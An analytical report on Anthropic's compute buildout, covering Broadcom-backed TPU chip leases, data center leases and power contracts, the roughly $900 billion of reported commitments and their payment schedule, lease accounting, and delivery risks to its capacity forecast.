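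One dedicated data center is planned for Hawesville, Kentucky. The developer, TeraWulf, will deliver about 401 megawatts to Anthropic between late 2027 and early 2028 under a 20-year lease, which Cape Fear Advisors found in a July 2026 TeraWulf filing. Anthropic rents directly from TeraWulf there, whereas at Lake Mariner it rents through Fluidstack.

In August 2026, the Australian asset manager Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centers, at first mostly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds run by Macquarie will own the company together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic will be the main tenant at each site.

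Reports differ on who will run the data centers. According to *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, Anthropic had more than a dozen preliminary agreements in June, totaling over a gigawatt, and wanted to operate the facilities itself. Forlini, drawing on the registration statement, reports that the partners will manage them. The plan may have changed over the summer, or Anthropic may use both arrangements.

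### The $125.2 billion lease

KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story, reports that the $125.2 billion is for TPU capacity. Forlini describes the sum alongside the data center leases, but it is not rent on buildings. The length of the commitment is also consistent with chip leasing, since Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years. The sum excludes interest, so the total cost will be higher.

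The lease probably covers the capacity that Broadcom announced in April. According to a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom, starting in 2027. In an earlier deal, lenders provided $35 billion for a little over one gigawatt of chips. At that price, 3.5 gigawatts would cost up to $122 billion, which is very close to the rent before interest.

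$125.2 billion spread evenly over five years is about $25 billion a year. Payments should start lower because the chips will arrive over many months.

### Who buys the chips

Anthropic leases the TPUs from a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to borrow the money and buy the chips from Broadcom. To buy them outright, Anthropic would need tens of billions of dollars for each gigawatt.

Webull quoted Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying the arrangement was for AI developers "who otherwise might have difficulty getting access to our technology". The vehicle pays Broadcom when it buys the chips, years before Anthropic finishes paying rent.

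Lenders have financed two of these vehicles for Anthropic so far.

| | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Financing | about $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Main lenders and arrangers | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Broadcom's guarantee | up to $29 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Chips due | from mid-2026 | from 2027 |

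The first vehicle's chips are for sites that use Fluidstack, according to Apollo (2026), one of the two investment firms behind the vehicle. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the debt at roughly $36 billion and lists New York, Texas and Louisiana among the reported locations.

Three banks are arranging the second vehicle's senior loans, which it must repay first. Two unnamed sources in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* put these loans at $43.5 billion. Blackstone has committed money to the junior loans, which carry more risk. Broadcom's guarantee equals the amount of the senior loans, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), which calls the guarantee "residual value support".

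The guarantee protects the lenders if Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for less than the vehicle owes. Suppose this happened to the first vehicle soon after delivery, and the chips sold for only $15 billion. If the guarantee also covers the senior loans, the senior lenders would take the $15 billion and Broadcom would owe them another $14 billion. The junior lenders would lose their $6 billion.

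Broadcom is therefore taking a large financial risk on Anthropic. Seaport Research analyst Jay Goldberg told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet in the same way and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned, according to KSL, that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028 for several AI developers, including OpenAI. At the first deal's price, that could cost up to $700 billion.

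### Whether the figures overlap

Adding the vehicles' debts to Anthropic's rent would count the same chips twice, because the vehicles borrow to buy the chips and use the rent to repay what they borrowed.

It is harder to tell which chips the $125.2 billion covers. The second vehicle almost certainly overlaps with that sum, because Broadcom says the $63 billion is part of the capacity agreement it had already announced, with deliveries from 2027. By the estimate above, $63 billion would buy about half of the 3.5 gigawatts, so Broadcom or other vehicles would have to finance the rest.

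The $125.2 billion probably doesn't cover the first vehicle's chips. Those were due from mid-2026, and $125.2 billion is about the right price for the later 3.5 gigawatts alone. If the first vehicle's chips are separate, Anthropic owes rent on them too and will pay more than $125.2 billion for leased TPUs.

The $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun by the end of June may also include both of these leases, so adding that total could count them twice.

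### Paying rent with notes

Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The agreement, which Rijo describes, took effect on 31 March 2026. Anthropic gets no cash from it, but when a quarter's rent comes due, it can give Broadcom a note for part of the rent and owe that part as debt.

The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic doesn't pay in cash. Instead, the interest is added to the debt each quarter and compounds. If Anthropic paid $10 billion of rent with these notes, it would owe another $225 million after three months. After five years without repayment, the total debt would be about $15.6 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest, at which $10 billion would grow to about $19 billion over the same five years.

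In practice, Anthropic would issue notes over time. If it issued $2.1 billion every quarter, about a third of its average quarterly rent, it would reach the full $42 billion after five years and owe about $52 billion with interest.

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom would then become a shareholder instead of being repaid, and the other shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of the company. Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in the contracts it filed, so it is hard to estimate how many shares Broadcom might receive.

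Anthropic said before its IPO that it didn't expect to sell any notes until the offering was complete. Now that it has raised $81.3 billion, it has less reason to sell them, since 9% is expensive for a company with that much cash. The notes look more useful as a reserve for a year when rent rises faster than revenue.

The notes may be less useful in a crisis. If Anthropic missed certain payments, a large part of the remaining rent could come due at once, and the company might not be able to pay it with the notes, KSL reports. Anthropic has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

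If Broadcom had to honor both guarantees in full and accepted the maximum in notes, it would have $114.5 billion at stake, close to the $115 billion of AI chip revenue it expects in its 2027 financial year. The true maximum is probably lower because the vehicles repay their loans over time, and the second one may collect some of the rent that Anthropic could otherwise have paid to Broadcom in notes.

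### What Direct saves and what it adds

Direct seems cheaper than a full cloud service from a neocloud in a rough comparison. If the $125.2 billion covers 3.5 gigawatts for five years, the chips cost about $7.2 million per megawatt per year before interest. Interest at 8% would raise that to about $8.8 million. A building with power might add $2 million, close to what the developer Hut 8 charges at a site in Louisiana. Electricity, staff and repairs might add another $1 million.

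That makes about $12 million, against $16.2 million at Nscale. On one gigawatt, Anthropic would save more than $4 billion a year. But TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs don't do the same amount of work per megawatt. Google may well also charge less for TPUs in its own cloud than Nscale charges for GPUs, so the saving compared with Google's cloud could be much smaller.

Anthropic also gains control, because it can choose the chips and decide which jobs get them, and no cloud company can move its machines to another customer. But it still depends on suppliers. Broadcom provides the hardware, leases some of it to Anthropic, gives guarantees to the lenders and may become a creditor or shareholder. Anthropic warns investors that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest", and that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could limit how much compute it gets. However, Broadcom expects Anthropic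 to be its largest compute customer in 2027, so it has a lot to lose from treating Anthropic badly.

The extra risk is mostly about timing, because if the chips and the building aren't ready at the same time, Anthropic may owe rent on one while it waits for the other.

At the prices above, the 401-megawatt building in Kentucky would cost Anthropic about $67 million a month, and enough chips to fill it would cost about $290 million a month. Anthropic would waste almost $900 million if the chips arrived three months before the building was ready and their rent started on delivery, compared with about $200 million if the building stood empty for three months. This difference supports Anthropic's policy of securing buildings first, even if some stand empty for a while.

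### Fluidstack, TeraWulf and Hut 8

Anthropic's work with Fluidstack predates most of its other direct contracts. In November 2025 the two companies announced a $50 billion program to build data centers in the United States, beginning in Texas and New York.

Developers and lenders must be providing most of the $50 billion that Anthropic presented as its own investment, because Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic will repay them through rent.

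The first vehicle's $35 billion of chips probably counts toward the $50 billion. In Nscale's planning documents, a campus costs about $53 billion per gigawatt, including chips, buildings and power. At that rate, $50 billion would pay for roughly one gigawatt, and the first vehicle's chips are for slightly more than one gigawatt at Fluidstack's sites.

TeraWulf and Hut 8, which supply some of the buildings, both began as Bitcoin miners. Mining, like AI, takes a lot of electricity, so these companies already had large sites with power connections, or knew how to get them, when AI companies began looking for space.

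Hut 8 announced in December 2025 that it had leased 245 megawatts at its River Bend campus in Louisiana to Fluidstack for 15 years, at a total rent of $7.0 billion. Anthropic is the intended user, and Google backs the lease payments. The rent is about $1.9 million per megawatt per year and covers a building with power but no computers.

Hut 8 and TeraWulf take different risks on Anthropic. Hut 8 leases to Fluidstack, and Google will cover the rent if Fluidstack can't pay. In Kentucky, TeraWulf depends on Anthropic itself to pay the rent for 20 years. Google and Anthropic were discussing guarantees for Anthropic's own leases in June, but Cape Fear Advisors' description of the Kentucky lease doesn't mention a guarantee.

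### Five-year chips in 20-year buildings

Anthropic leases TPUs for five years but has committed to some buildings and power supplies for 20 years. It will have to fill the Kentucky building with chips about four times before the lease ends, and it doesn't yet know what most of those chips will be or who will finance them. At $2 million per megawatt per year, the building would cost about $16 billion over 20 years. One set of chips would cost about $14 billion at today's prices, so four sets would cost about $56 billion.

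A data center hall designed in 2026 could need expensive changes by 2032 to house newer chips, because each recent generation has used more power per rack and needed stronger cooling. Newer racks could also reach the site's power limit before they fill the floor, leaving Anthropic able to use only part of the space.

The power contracts are the hardest to get out of. Global Data Center Hub reports that some require payments that rise every year, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Some planned sites will burn natural gas, and Anthropic pays for the fuel with no cap on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's electricity purchases and promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

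Anthropic's fuel costs have no cap, but they are small next to the cost of chips. A one-gigawatt site running around the clock on gas engines would use roughly 75 million MMBtu of gas a year (the MMBtu is the US unit for pricing gas). If the price rose from $4 to $10 per MMBtu, the site would cost Anthropic about $450 million more a year. Chips for the same site would cost nearly $9 billion a year.

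Global Data Center Hub sees more risk in the power plants than in the leased chips if Anthropic can't pay. A lender can take back the chips and rent or sell them elsewhere, but a gas plant built for one customer is hard to move. Its owner is relying on Anthropic to stay solvent for two decades.

This may overstate the difference. A site with a building and a working power supply would be attractive to another AI company as long as such sites remain scarce, and it should hold its value much better than five-year-old chips. But this argument is strongest if only Anthropic fails. If demand for AI fell everywhere, many tenants would give up space at the same time.

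The short chip leases protect Anthropic from part of the risk. If business is poor in the early 2030s, it can let them expire without ordering replacement chips, which would remove about three quarters of a site's cost. But it would still owe roughly $800 million a year until about 2048 for the empty building in Kentucky.

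## What the commitments add up to

Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute and the buildings and power to support it. This latest reported total comes from the version of its registration statement filed on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nscale's contract, at up to $44.6 billion, is about 5% of that total.

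Press reports in September and October gave totals from $475 billion to $800 billion. Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing, so reporters added up different parts of it. Anthropic also kept enlarging its contracts during this period. The table shows what each total seems to include.

| Total | Version of the filing | Computing services | Chip leases | Building leases | Estimates beyond the signed sums |
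| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $475 billion | 26 October | yes | no | no | no |
| $518 billion | September draft | yes, but not Nscale | yes | no | AMD only |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes |
| $630 billion | 26 October | yes | yes | no | unclear |
| $750 billion | 26 October | yes | yes | no | probably |
| $800 billion | 26 October | probably | probably | probably | unclear |
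| $895.4 billion | 2 November | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Where the smaller totals came from

The $518 billion is the easiest to check. Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft in September and listed the sums for six partners, in a story KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The sums were $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of chip leases involving Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and more than $20 billion for capacity from AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. This total mixes three minimums with a maximum (SpaceX) and an estimate (AMD). It leaves out buildings and also Nscale, which had signed its contracts five weeks earlier.

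The $475 billion, which Kahn reported when the public version came out, covers only computing services. Four suppliers account for $389.9 billion of it, exactly the sum of the October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft plus SpaceX's new maximum of $120.5 billion. The other $85.1 billion covers Nscale, the neocloud Lambda, and possibly others. If Nscale's contract counts in full, the rest comes to $40.5 billion.

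*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven contracts for services and equipment leases and gets $630 billion. This total probably covers the same services as Kahn's $475 billion, plus the chip leases. Adding the $161.2 billion of leases in the September draft to Kahn's figure gives $636 billion, within 1% of Tully's.

Kahn's other total, "as much as $750 billion", is harder to explain. Kahn attributes the increase from $475 billion to chip leases, but the $275 billion difference is much more than the leases in the September draft. It is almost exactly the sum of the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease and $150 billion, the top of Anthropic's estimate for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. If Kahn added those two amounts, the total includes money that Anthropic expects to spend but hasn't committed.

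Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion includes the same estimate. The rest is $417 billion that Forlini says Anthropic signed for on 31 December 2025. That date can't be right, because Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025 and another $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't begun, according to Global Data Center Hub. It isn't clear which contracts make up the $417 billion, so Forlini's range is the least useful of the totals.

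Mowshowitz, who read the full October filing, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. So did Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, whose headline calls them TPU and GPU contracts. Three figures reported by Global Data Center Hub come close to this:

- $265.6 billion of purchase commitments on 30 June
- $321.4 billion of leases signed by 30 June but not yet begun
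- about $245 billion of minimums from contracts signed or amended after 30 June

These commitments total $832 billion. If the $800 billion figure comes from this sum, Downing's headline is too narrow, because the sum also includes Amazon's Trainium chips and many buildings.

Global Data Center Hub warned against adding these figures because they overlap. For example, an amended contract could appear in both the June figure and the later one. But when Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, a week after publishing it, it filled in the blank with a larger number, $895.4 billion. Rijo describes this figure as covering purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September. Either the overlap was small or new contracts more than offset it.

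### The total by supplier

The table below breaks down the 2 November total of $895.4 billion, because Anthropic's split between firm and conditional contracts applies to that figure. The later total of $900.9 billion is less than 1% higher.

The total counts each chip once, as rent Anthropic pays, and leaves out the $98 billion that finance companies are raising to buy those chips. It also leaves out the cloud companies' investments in Anthropic and the $50 billion Fluidstack program, which Anthropic will mostly pay for through rent.

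| Supplier | Type of contract | Amount | Share of total | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | cloud service, minimum | $121.3 billion | 14% | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | cloud service, minimum | $110.0 billion | 12% | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | cloud service, minimum | $44.9 billion | 5% | after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
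| Broadcom | chip leases | $161.2 billion | 18% | only after a default |
| SpaceX | computing service, notice period only | about $20 billion (estimate) | 2% | no, but it can cancel the rest |
| Nscale | computing service, maximum | $44.6 billion | 5% | if Nscale misses its conditions |
| Akamai, Volta and CoreWeave | computing services | about $28 billion | 3% | unknown |
| Everything else | mostly buildings and power, by elimination | about $365 billion | 41% | partly |
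| Total | | $895.4 billion | 100% | |

The Broadcom figure comes from the September draft and may have changed, but it helps show whether the $125.2 billion lease includes the chips bought by the first finance company. The figure is $36.0 billion higher than the lease, and the first company borrowed roughly that amount. So its chips are probably under a separate lease, and Anthropic owes rent on both.

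The figure in SpaceX's row is inferred. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) separate the SpaceX deal from Anthropic's longer-term commitments and expect the latter to cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Conditional contracts add $4.3 billion. Subtracting both from Anthropic's own figure for that year, $69.8 billion, leaves $19.7 billion, which is about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice on the earliest possible dates. The $895.4 billion therefore seems to count only the part of the SpaceX deal that Anthropic can no longer avoid. If it counted the full $120.5 billion, the last row would shrink to about $265 billion.

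Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and put Anthropic's commitment to Akamai at about $11.6 billion, more than six times the $1.8 billion Akamai announced in May. Anthropic doesn't name Akamai in the prospectus. The amounts for Volta and CoreWeave come from press reports. Any of the three could have contracts that Anthropic counts differently.

The last row is the most uncertain. It has to include Lambda, and perhaps other computing services, but most of it is probably long leases on buildings and power supplies. One reason to think so is the June total of $321.4 billion for leases that hadn't begun. Even if that total included all $161.2 billion of the chip leases, about $160 billion would be for other things.

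The payment dates support the same conclusion. About $449 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. The three cloud minimums, the Broadcom leases and Nscale would account for about $190 billion of that if Anthropic paid them evenly. The other $260 billion or so must come mostly from contracts that run well into the 2030s and 2040s, and the 20-year contracts Anthropic has described are for power and data centers. At $2 million per megawatt per year, $365 billion would rent about nine gigawatts of powered buildings for 20 years. Nine gigawatts seems high, so some of the money is probably for chips, finished services or fuel, though the split can't be determined from public sources.

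### What Anthropic has to pay

Reports that 80% or 70% of the commitments are non-cancelable refer to different totals.

The 80% is a share of the $518 billion in September's draft. The cloud minimums and Broadcom leases in that draft add up to $413.7 billion, or 79.8%. The SpaceX and AMD contracts make up the rest.

Tully's figure of 70% of the $630 billion comes to about $441 billion. The cloud minimums in the October filing and September's Broadcom leases total $430.6 billion, or 68%, so either Tully rounded the percentage or the leases had grown by about $10 billion.

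The percentage fell between the two versions even though Anthropic's firm obligations had grown. Microsoft's minimum rose by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion. But SpaceX's maximum, most of which Anthropic can cancel, rose by $36 billion, and the later version added Nscale, whose contract depends on financing and construction.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total comes from contracts that someone has a right to terminate or that depend on conditions, such as suppliers getting loans, sites and regulatory approvals. That leaves $681.6 billion, or about 76% of the total, in firmer commitments.

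Anthropic can't simply decide not to spend the $213.8 billion. Nscale's contract, which is almost certainly included in that figure and would make up about a fifth of it, doesn't allow Anthropic to leave just because it needs less compute. If Nscale raises the money and meets its deadlines, Anthropic has to go ahead. The SpaceX contract is the only large one that Anthropic is known to be able to end for its own reasons, and most of that money doesn't seem to be in the total.

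The firm $681.6 billion isn't guaranteed to the suppliers either, because they still have to deliver the capacity.

Anthropic could also end up spending much more than $900.9 billion. It would pay SpaceX roughly another $100 billion if it stayed until 2029. It expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital. Most of this is for the later TPU capacity, and the other $25 billion could be for the AMD deal, though the reports don't say so. These would bring the total to around $1.15 trillion to $1.18 trillion. If Anthropic left SpaceX early and every conditional contract fell through, the total would be a little under $700 billion.

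### When the payments are due

Anthropic has disclosed how the full total divides into three broad periods. The amounts below come from EconoTimes' report on the 10 November version, except for the last two rows and the averages, which are calculated from the report's figures.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
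| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The heaviest payments therefore come between late 2027 and 2030, when the Nscale site, the Kentucky building and most of the leased TPUs are supposed to be in use. Nscale's full rent of $7.4 billion a year would be about 6% of the average annual bill in that period.

Anthropic's commitments fall steeply between 2031 and 2045, which the average for those years doesn't show. The Google and Microsoft contracts end in 2033 and Amazon's in 2036, and the chip leases last only five years. Under today's contracts, Anthropic would owe little except rent and power by the early 2040s, though if it is still in business then, it will have signed new ones.

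Another table in the filing gives amounts by calendar year, but it leaves out leases that haven't begun and contracts signed more recently. Cape Fear Advisors quote $5.2 billion from it for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. These amounts are far lower than the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 because of those omissions.

The yearly figures still help show how the cloud payments grow. Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums average about $34 billion a year, but the table lists only $29.2 billion for 2027, including payments to other suppliers. Some of the gap may come from increases that Anthropic agreed to in October. The rest suggests that the minimums start low and rise. If so, the cloud companies will collect more after 2030 than they would under equal yearly payments.

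Anthropic's spending over the year could exceed $70.7 billion. If the SpaceX estimate is right, the figure includes no SpaceX payments after May 2027. Keeping the SpaceX machines through September would cost roughly $15 billion more. Anthropic may also use more cloud capacity than its minimums require.

### Why $321.4 billion of leases was not on the balance sheet

Anthropic's balance sheet for 30 June, which lists what the company owned and owed that day, does not include $321.4 billion of leases it had already signed. This is normal under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases.

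The standard has a tenant record a lease on its commencement date, the day the owner makes the building or equipment available for use. Signing the contract isn't enough. Until that day Anthropic has nothing to use, and the developer may never finish the building. But because the promise is so large, Anthropic has to describe it in the notes to its accounts, which is where the $321.4 billion appears. (There is an exception for a tenant that controls a building during construction, which may have to record it earlier.)

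When the lease begins, Anthropic records an asset and a liability on its balance sheet. The asset is the right to use the building or chips for the length of the lease, and the liability is the rent it still owes. Both start at about the same amount, so recording them leaves the company's net worth about the same and involves no cash payment.

The liability is smaller than the total rent because accountants discount future payments, treating a dollar due in 2045 as worth much less than a dollar due now. The Kentucky building's rent is an estimated $800 million a year for 20 years, or $16 billion in total. At a discount rate of 8%, the liability would start at about $7.9 billion. In the first year Anthropic would pay $800 million, but about $630 million of that would count as interest, so the liability would fall by only about $170 million.

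The type of lease determines how the cost appears on the income statement. A building lease like this one would probably be an operating lease, which spreads the rent evenly, so Anthropic would record an expense of about $800 million each year.

Chip leases are more likely to be finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases made with a loan. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it lasts for most of the equipment's working life or if the rent covers nearly all of the equipment's value. Suppose Anthropic leases $10 billion worth of chips for five years at 8% interest. It would pay about $2.5 billion a year, but its recorded expenses would be $2 billion a year in depreciation plus interest that falls from $800 million in the first year to about $190 million in the last. Over the five years, the expenses would equal the payments, but more of the expense would be recorded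 in the early years.

Companies normally report the interest on a finance lease below operating profit. The same chips could therefore affect Anthropic's operating profit differently depending on whether it rents them through a cloud service or a finance lease. This will matter when comparing its compute costs over the next few years, as more leases begin.

Global Data Center Hub reports that the $321.4 billion of leases begin between 2026 and 2028. If about half of that sum is chip rent that already excludes interest and the rest is 20-year building rent, the leases would add about $240 billion of liabilities as they began. The balance sheet would never show quite that much, because Anthropic would be paying off early leases as later ones started. Still, its reported debts will rise sharply in 2027 and 2028 even if it signs nothing new. If a building is late, the increase would be delayed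 too, since a lease that hasn't begun appears only in the notes to the financial statements.

Most cloud contracts never go through this process. If the supplier decides which machines do the work, Anthropic is buying a service. It records the cost as it uses the service, or as it becomes liable for a shortfall, and discloses the remaining minimum in the notes as a purchase commitment. Such contracts probably account for most of the $265.6 billion of purchase commitments in June. The three cloud minimums in the September draft add up to $252.5 billion, equal to 95% of the June total.

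Nscale's contract isn't in either June figure, because the companies signed it in August. It could count as a lease, because Anthropic seems to be taking a whole building, or as a service, because Nscale will run the machines. The classification depends on how much control the contract gives Anthropic over particular machines. If it counts as a lease, most of the $44.6 billion will stay off Anthropic's balance sheet until Nscale hands over the first working computers, due in late 2027.

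## From signed contracts to working capacity

Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, forecasts that Anthropic's computing capacity could grow from about 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028. Parekh (2026) cites the forecast in *AI*, a post on Anthropic's data centers, and notes for comparison that Microsoft's entire Azure cloud ran on about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The deliveries listed in the table come from the suppliers' contracts and announcements.

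| Year | Forecast capacity | Increase | Some of the deliveries due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | — | — |
| 2026 | 5 GW | 3.6 GW | SpaceX, Trainium at Amazon, TPUs at Google, first Fluidstack sites |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 4.5 GW | Volta, Louisiana, first part of Kentucky, first of the 3.5 GW of TPUs from Broadcom |
| 2028 | over 15 GW | at least 5.5 GW | most of Nscale's building, rest of Kentucky, more TPUs |

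Nscale's 0.46 gigawatts would be about 3% of the 2028 total. The first machines are due in late 2027, so most of the capacity will probably count toward 2028, when it would provide about 8% of the year's increase. Anthropic could still come close to the forecast if it lost the Nscale site, but not if it lost several sites of that size.

### Contracted and running capacity

The forecast appears to be for capacity that Anthropic can use, but its 2028 figure of 15 gigawatts is about as large as everything the company had signed for by September 2026. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), The Information counted 14.8 gigawatts in deals from the previous 11 months, plus one or two gigawatts that Anthropic had reserved earlier. To reach the 2028 figure from these deals alone, Anthropic would need nearly every supplier to deliver in full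 by then.

This looks optimistic. Google's five gigawatts are spread over five years, and Amazon's contract runs for ten. InterCapital says Broadcom will supply its 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 through 2031, although those may be the years of the lease rather than the deliveries. New contracts could make up the difference, but a data center that Anthropic signs for in 2027 may well not be ready in 2028.

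Much of the capacity also has no known location. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's electricity use, ties only 5.9 to 9.6 of the 15 gigawatts to specific sites. Some of the rest may be in buildings that the cloud companies haven't named. Even for a known site, the announced size can be misleading because, as Epoch AI points out, large data centers open in stages and companies don't always say when each stage will start.

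Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which gives a rough check on the 2026 figure. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute came from SpaceX at about $34 million per megawatt per year, that money paid for roughly 600 megawatts. The other $4.9 billion would pay for 1.2 gigawatts at Nscale's price, or 2.4 gigawatts at half that price. Anthropic was therefore probably using between 1.8 and 3 gigawatts, and would need at least two more gigawatts by the end of December to reach five.

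Some of this gap may come from different ways of counting. Hut 8's Louisiana campus, for example, will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute. At that ratio, five gigawatts of site power would yield 3.7 gigawatts of usable compute.

### Power connections and generators

Global Data Center Hub considers power the main limit on Anthropic's expansion, but in Australia the current limit is a planning decision. The state of Queensland has told a local council to wait 60 business days, about three months, before deciding on a 1.44-gigawatt campus for Anthropic. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the state is finishing its rules for data centers and may take over the decision. A subsidiary of the oil company Shell has objected to the campus, which would be more than three times the size of Nscale's first building.

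A developer that generates its own electricity doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will provide about 2.5 gigawatts for Anthropic, a quarter of the power at the sites the project identified. But generators can be hard to get too. According to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic took over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators for $3.4 billion. It presumably did this because new orders would have taken longer.

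The generators cost $2 million per megawatt. Chips for 1.7 gigawatts would cost nearly $60 billion at the price of the first batch of leased TPUs, so the generators are worth buying if they get the chips running even a few months sooner.

Utilities may connect a data center earlier if its owner promises to cut power use during the few hours a year when demand is highest. Parekh reports that two energy research firms recommend such deals. They should suit a company with many sites, since it can send customers' requests to another site for an afternoon, though a training run would have to pause.

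### Chips and memory

A finished building can still lack chips. In late November the Japanese bank Nomura cut its estimate of Nvidia's 2026 deliveries of Rubin-family chips by 19%, to 1.63 million, and shifted more deliveries into 2027. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) attributes the change to production constraints and SpaceX's building plans.

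Volta is the most exposed of Anthropic's suppliers, because half of its Norwegian site is supposed to be ready for Vera Rubin machines by the end of December. Nscale has almost a year longer. It needs a little over 2,000 racks, less than 3% of the 75,000 racks of 72 GPUs that Nomura expects in 2027, but SpaceX and the hyperscalers will want many of the same racks.

In July the analysis firm SemiAnalysis said that circuit board problems would delay Kyber, Nvidia's next rack design, to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied this (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Nscale shouldn't need Kyber, which is for the later Rubin Ultra chips. A delay could still make Nscale's chips harder to get if companies waiting for Rubin Ultra bought Vera Rubin instead.

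Every family of AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack next to the processor so that it can read a model's parameters quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. If they can't make enough, Anthropic can't avoid the shortage by switching from GPUs to TPUs or Trainium.

### Construction and credit

Delays are common across the industry. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that as much as half of the year's new capacity could be late. In October, the Financial Times counted at least 47 large American projects that had been late, withdrawn or unable to get approval during the year. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) summarizes the story, including the newspaper's criticism that AI companies in a hurry had relied on inexperienced builders.

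When Anthropic announced its Fluidstack program, The Real Deal (2025) reported that the first sites would open in 2026, and Anthropic's first dedicated data center did start running this year. But Microsoft has had late deliveries of rented GPUs, and Nscale has had trouble at its site in Norway. Builders are trying to save time by doing more work in factories. Parekh reports that, according to the equipment maker Vertiv, its prefabricated bundles of power, battery and cooling equipment halve typical installation time.

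Epoch AI concluded from its study of Lake Mariner that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI compute. That is plausible for projects backed by Google or Broadcom, but Anthropic's newer suppliers are less secure. In November, Anthropic amended its registration statement to warn that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners can't get financing.

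Cape Fear Advisors found several contracts with this risk. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda can't secure the lease on a building. AMD's deal depends partly on agreement on prices and financing. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to finance Monarch and is still about $30 billion short. CoreWeave is already operating at scale, but its shares fell 23.6% in one week in October, and some of its bonds traded at prices that suggest investors fear a default.

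Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centers. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies. The claim is also too broad, since banks and investors agreed to provide $63 billion for Anthropic's leased TPUs in the same month. But that deal had Broadcom's guarantee, and lenders may well turn away a small neocloud without one.

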